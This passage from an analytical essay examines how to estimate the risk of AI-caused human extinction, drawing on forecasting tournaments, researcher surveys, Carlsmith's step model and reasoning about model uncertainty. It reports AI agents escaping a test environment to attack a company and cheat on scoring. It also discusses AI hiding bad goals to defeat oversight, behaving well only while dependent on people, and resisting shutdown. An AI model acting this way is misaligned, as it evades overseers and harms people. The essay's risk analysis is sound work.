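Alexander is less convincing about what should replace Cowen's agnosticism. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This repeats the mistake he has just criticised, because the figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the choice is between AI killing everyone and AI not killing everyone, each gets 50%. If the second possibility is split into AI ruling over people and AI serving them, the probability of extinction drops to a third.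 Alexander says his own estimate of 33% comes from long thought about the question, not from a rule about ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask him to show how he got it.

A defender of Cowen could reply that he claimed only that people will face deep uncertainty whether or not they build advanced AI, not that everything would be fine. If nobody can tell which path is more likely to end in catastrophe, perhaps the unknown dangers cancel out and the decision should rest on the visible benefits. This argument is much better than the fallacy, but it assumes the dangers are about equal, and judging that takes at least a rough comparison of probabilities. There are specific reasons to think that building machines more capable than people adds to the danger, and also reasons to think that such machines would help against pandemics. Comparing the probabilities requires weighing these reasons,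 and saying that "no one can foresee those futures" doesn't do that.

It may be possible to do this without good data. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) developed a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a decision well enough to make it. They tried it on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They found that even with extreme uncertainty and no direct measurements, people can still tie a decision to structural and theoretical arguments. This lets people inspect a long argument step by step, though the steps may still be false.

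### Whether people could correct a mistake

In Cowen's historical examples, such as the printing press and fossil fuels, carrying on was tolerable because people survived and could repair some of the damage. They could argue with bad books, end wars and clean up smoke, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make repairs. Carrying on with superintelligence makes sense only if people would notice a serious error while they could still do something about it.

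Richards and colleagues argue that people would know in advance if the danger of extinction were becoming credible, so they needn't make it a global priority yet. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories. Getting there would take a long time, and each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint.

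AI systems do depend on humans, but this protects people only while the dependence lasts. A system that needed humans would have good reason to behave well towards them whatever its goals, so its good behaviour before a checkpoint would reveal little about what it would do afterwards. Checkpoints of this kind also offer less protection against misuse, because someone who uses AI to design a pathogen doesn't need an automated economy.

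Besides, a checkpoint is useful only if people can agree to stop there. Cowen doubts that countries can cooperate even on trade or on ending a war, and he thinks society has already committed to AI. If he is right, people might see the warning and carry on anyway, because no company or country would trust the others to stop. His pessimism about cooperation is as much a reason to doubt that anyone could correct a mistake later as it is to doubt that a pause would work today.

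Besides their argument about checkpoints, Richards and his co-authors call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and compare it to a large asteroid strike, on which society spends relatively little because the chance is low. Astronomers can calculate that chance, but the comparison also depends on an estimate for AI of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify.

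## Whether forecasts of AI extinction carry information

A weather forecast carries information because it rains more often after forecasters say 80% than after they say 20%. Nobody can run that check on forecasts of extinction, so the evidence has to be indirect. If the forecasts depend on the actual danger and not just on who is forecasting, people's estimates should converge when they share their reasons, and people who predict near-term AI developments accurately should tend toward the same side on the long-term risk. The estimates also shouldn't depend much on how the question is worded. Researchers have looked at all three, and the results are mostly discouraging.

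### The 2022 tournament

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tried to get around these problems, from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

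The participants forecast alone at first, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. For questions that nobody can settle for decades, they used reciprocal scoring.

The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The AI experts disagreed more among themselves than the two groups' medians did, although people usually describe the results as a disagreement between experts and superforecasters. The top of the experts' middle half is 48 times the bottom, while their median is about eight times the superforecasters' median.

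The organisers had hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in the peer-reviewed *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a result soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

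That last finding suggests that some of the worried experts were used to being around people who agreed with them, but the superforecasters didn't change their minds either. If either side had decisive evidence, four months and some prize money should have been enough to convey at least part of it. More likely, both sides relied heavily on their existing beliefs about how fast technology changes and how hard humanity is to wipe out.

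The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to a top crux like this to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

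The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This is a far wider event than extinction, so they hadn't settled their original dispute. But the closer forecasts suggest that many sceptics don't think AI is harmless, and expect the dangers to arrive slowly.

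A later incident shows why a crux may settle so little. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. A worried expert can see this as the early stage of what she predicted, while a sceptic can reply that breaking out to cheat on a test is far from surviving without human help, so neither has to change their forecast for 2100 by much.

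### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these questions were about AI's scores on three standard tests and its performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

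| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The group with the lower extinction estimates underestimated AI progress more. That is some reason to think its extinction estimates are too low as well. Someone who thinks powerful AI is a century away will put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 near zero, and evidence of faster progress undermines the basis for that estimate.

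The other results weaken the inference. Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Experts had also expected faster progress in green technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. People who expect their own field to advance quickly will forecast well when it does, whether or not they have any special insight.

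The institute found no correlation between individuals' near-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of extinction. This is the most direct evidence available on whether good forecasters know something about the subject, and it suggests that a good record is no guide to which extinction estimate to trust. But the test isn't very sensitive. The accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen, and many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Simply predicting no change did at least as well as the typical participant, but someone who always predicts no change will be wrong about any danger that arrives suddenly.

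A rough calculation shows how much the AI results could matter. Suppose someone initially trusts the two groups equally, so her estimate of extinction by 2100 is about 1.7%, halfway between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The experts gave the AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. If she treats the four outcomes as one piece of evidence, she should now trust the experts two and a half times as much as the superforecasters, which raises her estimate to 2.3%. If she treats them as four independent pieces of evidence, she should trust the experts about 65 times as much, which raises it to almost 3%, still less than double her initial estimate. Both calculations also assume that a group that is right about test scores is more likely to be right about extinction, which the individual results do not show.

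More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

The institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of experts, alongside superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The superforecasters in this survey therefore no longer expect AGI later than the experts do. If superforecasters continue to give lower extinction estimates than experts, the main reason can't be that they expect slower progress.

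The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In an analysis that Insider.gr published in Greek, Bloomberg called the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Bloomberg concluded that AI probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high. Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive, so the panel's estimate is only an upper limit on the chance of extinction.

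### What AI researchers answer

The figure that newspapers quote most often comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the fourth survey, which collected answers in December 2024. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. They analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

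Survey respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three versions of the question combined, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter gave 1% or less, according to the political commentator Richard Hanania, who concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Because the question also covers disempowerment, none of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone.

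The low response rate is less damaging than it looks. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% among respondents would still correspond to about 34% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked for this kind of bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but it couldn't directly check whether worried people were more likely to reply. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

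Wording is a bigger problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that several versions of the survey question have produced similar answers. In 2023, the median was 5% for most versions but 10% for one that asked only about catastrophes caused by an inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should have produced the lower figure. Different people answered each version, so chance may explain some of the difference, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe in.

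The same researchers were even less consistent about dates. In the latest round, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart, and the organisers say they don't know why.

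*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes a more extreme case from the Forecasting Research Institute. In a survey, 912 college graduates were asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". Their median answer was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. At least one of those answers is worthless as an estimate, and perhaps both are. AI experts have thought more about the question and might give steadier answers, but they too mostly use percentages, a format in which 1% feels like a small number.

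AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that in both 2016 and 2022 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the extinction or disempowerment question was also 5% in 2023, but it had doubled to 10% by the end of 2024. This could mean that researchers learned something from a year of rapid progress, or only that a few of them changed their minds, since people tend to answer in round numbers and a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

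### Estimates built from steps

Some researchers split the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, rather than giving a single overall estimate. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021. He considers AI systems that can plan and act in the world better than people can, and whose goals might give them reason to gain power over humans. His argument has six steps, and he estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have come true. The last two columns of the table are illustrations and do not come from Carlsmith.

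| Step | Carlsmith | Three steps lowered | Five steps raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 90% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 15% | 90% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 25% | 80% |
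| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **0.56%** | **53%** |

Carlsmith's own figure comes from

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051.$$

Lowering three of the six inputs, none to an absurd level, cuts the result to about a ninth, while raising five of the six increases it tenfold. Carlsmith later revised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

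The method can also produce estimates that are consistently too low. titotal gives the example of Nate Silver, an election forecaster who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and $0.5^6$ is about 1.6%. He probably erred by treating the stages as independent. Surviving the first stage suggests that the forecaster underrated the candidate, so the estimated chance of surviving the next should rise. With 50% for the first stage and 80% for each of the other five, the estimate would have been about 16%.

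Carlsmith's instruction to assume the earlier steps should prevent this error, but it is hard to follow. By the fifth step, a reader has to imagine a world in which companies have built dangerous systems and failed to make them safe, and enormous damage has already occurred. Most people will partly keep imagining the world they know, where such things seem unlikely, so their overall estimate will be too low.

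Cappelen and his co-authors, whose four survival stories also form a chain, ask optimists which protection will work and how confident they are in it. Scientific barriers would have to hold back companies with enormous money and talent. A ban would need the agreement of countries that are racing each other. AI systems whose goals are compatible with ours would have to stay that way while competing with people for resources, and oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful. Cappelen and his co-authors conclude that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these stories.

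To keep the total risk below 1%, someone who thinks all four protections are equally good must give each at least a 68% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. If she gives barriers and a ban only a 10% chance each, she must give alignment and oversight about 89% each. An engineer who expects companies to fix faults as they appear might find 89% reasonable. The time scale also matters. Cappelen and his co-authors are asking about the next few thousand years, and a scientific barrier with almost no chance of lasting that long could easily last until 2100, the end of the period the tournament's forecasters had to consider.

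Correlated failures are a danger here too. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. But a system with bad goals that is clever enough to hide them may defeat both protections in the same way. If oversight fails in 80% of the cases where alignment has failed, both fail 16% of the time.

The number of steps also affects the answer. A person with no opinion who says 50% to every question gets 1.6% from Carlsmith's six steps and 6% from the four survival stories, just because Carlsmith divided the problem into more steps. So these models can't produce a reliable probability from people who don't have one, but they are useful for finding out where people disagree. Two people who give 0.5% and 5% may discover that they differ mainly about whether safe systems are much harder to build, and they can then look for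 evidence on that question.

Neither chain ends in extinction. Carlsmith's ends with humanity permanently losing power, and the survival stories count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that extinction needs a separate case, since people live in scattered places in very different conditions and some could adapt even after a global disaster. Anyone making that case would have to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery all fail. They set out what each stage would require but decline to estimate an overall probability. If half of Carlsmith's catastrophes killed everyone, his 5.1% would become an extinction estimate of about 2.6%, but the figure of one half would itself be a guess.

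### Forecasts that already assume a response

The tournament and the AI Impacts survey asked how likely a catastrophe is without saying what governments would do about it, so forecasters had to make their own assumptions. One of Hanania's readers commented that some optimistic forecasts must already allow for governments banning or seriously curbing the technology. If so, it makes no sense to cite those forecasts as a reason not to regulate.

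The superforecasters' median shows how large the effect could be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance that governments will regulate AI effectively, which would leave a 0.1% risk of extinction. She puts the risk without regulation at 5.7%. Her overall estimate is then

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 5.7\% = 0.38\%.$$

A minister who took her 0.38% as proof that regulation was unnecessary, and dropped it, would raise the risk fifteenfold by her own estimate. The survival stories make the assumption explicit, because a ban is one of their four protections. Someone who gives a ban a 50% chance of working halves their estimate of the total risk, so they can't use the lower estimate as an argument against the ban.

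High forecasts can depend on the assumption that nothing will be done to reduce the risk. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who repeat the 70% without that condition present a warning about inaction as an unconditional prediction.

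A survey at a public event at Harvard University added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) doesn't attribute the whole difference to the extra word, since people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already and AI had improved since 2023. The survey can't show how much each of these three factors contributed.

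*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, handled this better by telling them to assume business as usual, so a reader knows which future they had in mind. On that assumption, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so these weren't estimates of extinction.

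Nobody knows how many of the tournament's low forecasts depended on expected regulation. A superforecaster might equally have said 0.38% because she thought superintelligence was far off or extinction was hard to cause, in which case regulation would make little difference to her figure.

### What the figures are evidence of

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models' typical answer matched the median researcher's in the latest survey. The agreement provides almost no evidence about the risk, because the models learned from text people wrote, presumably including many articles about what experts think. They would have absorbed the same figure whether the danger was large or small.

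Human experts read those articles too. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's guess of 5% can become the moderate position in a community because others start from it or defer to it, even though a guess of 0.1% would have spread just as easily. So if a thousand researchers answer 10%, their answers are not a thousand independent measurements. As evidence of the probability, the figures are too weak for a government to tell whether the risk is 1% or 10%, or perhaps even whether it is 0.1%.

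Forecasts of AI extinction are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of how likely extinction is. The AI Impacts surveys show that serious concern is common among people who publish AI research, not just among a few campaigners or company employees. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone can hold that view about policy without having a particular probability in mind.

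It is harder to say whether the figures show that the risk can't be dismissed. Even the superforecasters, most of whom don't work on AI and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, gave a median of 0.38%. If the true figure is below one in 100,000, their median was too high by a factor of several hundred. An error that large is possible. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, out of modesty, gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A superforecaster who says 0.38% because anything lower would seem overconfident is making the same mistake on a smaller scale.

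The forecasts can't prove that the risk is more than tiny, but they don't support a minister who assumes it is tiny. The minister would need a reason based on AI itself, such as evidence that nobody can build superintelligence or that people could easily control it. Experts and superforecasters were paid to argue for four months, and no such reason persuaded those who thought the risk was higher.

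## How to allow for unknown unknowns

Forecasters can only weigh the possibilities they think of. People worried about AI say the real danger may be something nobody has imagined, while optimists say there may be a defence against it that nobody has imagined.

Besides these unimagined dangers and safeguards, people use "unknown unknowns" to mean possible mistakes in the argument behind an estimate, which could make the estimate too high or too low. They also use it to mean unforeseen effects, good or bad, of a policy meant to reduce the risk.

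Anyone who allows for only one of the four will get a biased answer. Suppose the routes to extinction that a forecaster can list add up to an 8% risk, and she adds two points for routes she can't imagine. If she also sees a 30% chance that some unimagined safeguard would stop the catastrophe, her total falls from 10% to 7%, which is below her original 8%.

### When the argument is wrong

Mistakes in the argument are the easiest of the four to treat mathematically. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but a reader wants to know the chance all things considered. With $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the argument being sound,

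$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the catastrophe would remain unlikely even then, with a chance of one in 1,000. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

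The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals which suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill a patient.

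An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but no physicist of his day knew that radioactive decay was heating it. Checking his calculations would not have revealed the error, so careful work offers little protection against a mistake in the theory.

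*Probing the Improbable* applies the same reasoning to its own argument. It supposes, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and people should take such reports at face value. The estimate still rises a hundredfold, from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### The collider case

Ord and his co-authors tried the method on particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the planet into more of itself. Others feared that the more powerful Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

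Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or stars. In 1999 one group used this argument to put the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion for each year the American collider ran. Ord and his co-authors counted about thirty steps in the argument. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

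The experts' safety case did turn out to have a gap. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone around to consider the question would live on a planet that had escaped. They corrected for this by using evidence about when planets formed, and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

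The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had a better answer for the Large Hadron Collider because they used several arguments instead of one. They argued that several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, any stable black holes made by cosmic rays had still been harmless, so one from the collider could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which known physics suggests it couldn't do. If that was wrong too, the black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth would naturally last, or be of a kind that would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

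A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Arguments about the same black holes may share a mistake, so the real protection is smaller, but it's still much better than rechecking a single argument.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk and published no probability. However, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a probability of less than $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford. The paper objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

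Ord and his co-authors also asked what someone would have to believe to find the collider acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, out of the 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without further argument, and wanted more analysis before anyone relied on the safety report.

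Their conclusion depends on the chance of disaster if the safety case is flawed, and they concede that people have very little idea what that chance is. A physicist could reply that if the safety case failed, she would fall back on her ordinary expectation that an experiment won't destroy the planet, and she might put the chance of disaster far below 0.15%. The formula can't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about what to believe if the safety case fails.

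### High estimates

If an estimate is very low, almost any mistake means the true risk is higher, because there is hardly any room below it. Ord and colleagues note that the reverse holds for very high estimates, and an estimate of 10% can be too high or too low. The table applies their formula to several cases, but only the first row comes from their paper.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total |
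|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about one in a million |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 5% | 90.4% |

Suppose someone's model puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, but the model has an even chance of being wrong. If the risk would be only 0.1% when the model is wrong, the total risk is about 5%. If it would be 30%, perhaps because the model left out misuse, the total is 20%. Allowing for model uncertainty can therefore raise or lower the estimate, because it moves the estimate toward whatever the person would believe without the model.

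Doubt also reduces a high estimate more slowly than people might expect. A sceptic who is 90% sure that the model is wrong still ends up at about 1%, and she would have to be about 99% sure to reach 0.2%. On the cost-benefit reasoning described earlier, a 1% risk can justify a lot of spending. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can measure her 90%, and they would be right. But anyone who calls the argument worthless is also giving it a probability, one very close to zero.

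Some estimates already include this kind of doubt. Hubinger's 10% was his personal view, which may already allow for the chance that his reasons are bad. If it does, halving it would count the same doubt twice. An estimate calculated from a chain of steps, such as Carlsmith's, does need correcting for the chance that the chain has the wrong structure. A minister given a figure should ask whether it is the result of one argument or the forecaster's view after considering how that argument could fail.

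Policies need the same treatment as risks. Suppose an analyst expects a restriction on AI to cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but sees a one in four chance that she has misunderstood its effects and that it would raise the risk to 12%, perhaps by driving the work to less careful companies. The expected reduction is then

$$0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 2 = 1 \text{ percentage point},$$

half of what she first thought. Leaving companies alone can have unforeseen effects as well, so this isn't a general argument for doing nothing. It mostly favours policies that a government can reverse when it discovers such an effect.

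### The mean and the median

When someone has several possible risks in mind, calculating expected value requires their mean, even if the median is far lower. For example, if 900 of 1,000 planets each face a 0.1% risk of extinction and the other 100 each face a 50% risk, we would expect extinction on about one planet in the first group and 50 in the second. A government that doesn't know which group its planet is in therefore faces a risk of about 5.1%, although the median is only 0.1%. The median here is the most likely level of risk, but it doesn't reflect how high the risk is in the riskiest tenth of cases.

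*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, shows how large the gap can be. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps modified to assume that AGI already existed. It then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer for every step at random and multiplied the answers together.

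The risk that AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe was below 3% in slightly more than half of the simulations, and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives much less weight to the few very high results. The simple mean is almost 10%, at least three times the median, which lies between 1.6% and 3%.

The gap comes from multiplying uncertain steps. Take six steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. In the median case, three are low and three are high, and the product is

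$$0.1^3 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.07\%.$$

The mean is $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%, more than twenty times as high. Over half of it comes from the one case in 64 where all six steps are at 90% and the risk is 53%. The risk is high only when every step is high, because a single low step makes the product small.

The essay concludes that most people overestimate the risk because they don't realise how many of the possible worlds are fairly safe. It is right about the number of safe worlds, but that doesn't make the mean too high. Geometric means can be a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts, but once a government has a range of risks it thinks it might face, it should use the simple mean in a cost-benefit analysis.

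The simulations also treat the six answers as unrelated, and according to the essay itself, the method is fragile if they aren't. If a single fact made all six steps easy or all six hard, the probability in the illustration above would be either 53% or almost zero, each equally likely, with a mean of about 27%. The simulations also describe only the opinions of 42 people, most of whom take the danger seriously.

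A better lesson from the essay is that governments should fund research into whether the risk is large or tiny. When a 5% estimate averages a scenario where the risk is large with one where it is tiny, learning which is real could justify either drastic measures or almost none. The same research would not change policy if the risk were 5% in every scenario.

### When speculation drives the estimate

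A few theories that predict a high risk can dominate an average, so anyone who gets another such theory included can raise the estimate. Suppose a minister puts the risk at 0.1%, and a visitor presents a theory on which extinction is certain. The minister finds it far-fetched but, out of modesty, gives it a 1% chance of being right. Her estimate rises to about 1.1%. If the visitor had instead presented a theory on which extinction is impossible, giving it the same 1% chance would have lowered her estimate only to 0.099%.

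*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* launch, discusses a version of this objection called Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, people could use them to prohibit almost anything. The paper replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. This answers Pascal's mugging but not the minister's problem, since people may give figures such as 1% only because they're reluctant to go lower.

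Ord and colleagues consider whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out that this would destroy the world. They answer that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a falling pencil could do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. That answer doesn't apply to AI, because people have proposed specific mechanisms by which AI could cause human extinction.

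The best protection against inflated means is to base a theory's probability on how well it is supported. There could be thousands of theories as odd as the visitor's. If they exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so the minister can't give each of them 1%. She shouldn't give the visitor's theory 1% unless she would give the same to a rival with equally weak support. She can reasonably give more to a theory that has made correct predictions, or that withstands criticism from people who want it to be false.

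Even with this protection, the mean stays high for dangers that are hard to study. If ten possible threats all look alike at first, a careful person might give each a 10% chance of ending humanity. Suppose scientists then find good data on nine and show that they are harmless, but can't study the tenth. The tenth is now the greatest threat on her list, though nobody has learned anything new about it. This may be part of the reason AI ranks high on lists of threats. She would still be right to worry most about the tenth threat until somebody can study it, while expecting that better evidence would probably reassure her.

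### Fat tails and unlimited losses

The economist Martin Weitzman extended this reasoning in a 2009 paper on climate change. What he called the dismal theorem concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. He showed that under certain conditions, the expected benefit of protecting the future is infinite.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to people each time a disaster halves their income, and each further halving is half as likely as the one before. Each halving adds $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$ times as much to the expected value of a saved dollar as the previous one, so the total grows without limit. If each halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, each would add only 0.4 times as much as the previous one, and the total would be finite.

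Weitzman traced the fat tail to ignorance. Even if losses follow a bell curve, someone inferring its width from a few observations can't rule out that it is very wide. Averaging over the possible widths produces a distribution with a fat tail, so a lack of data can make the extreme cases matter more.

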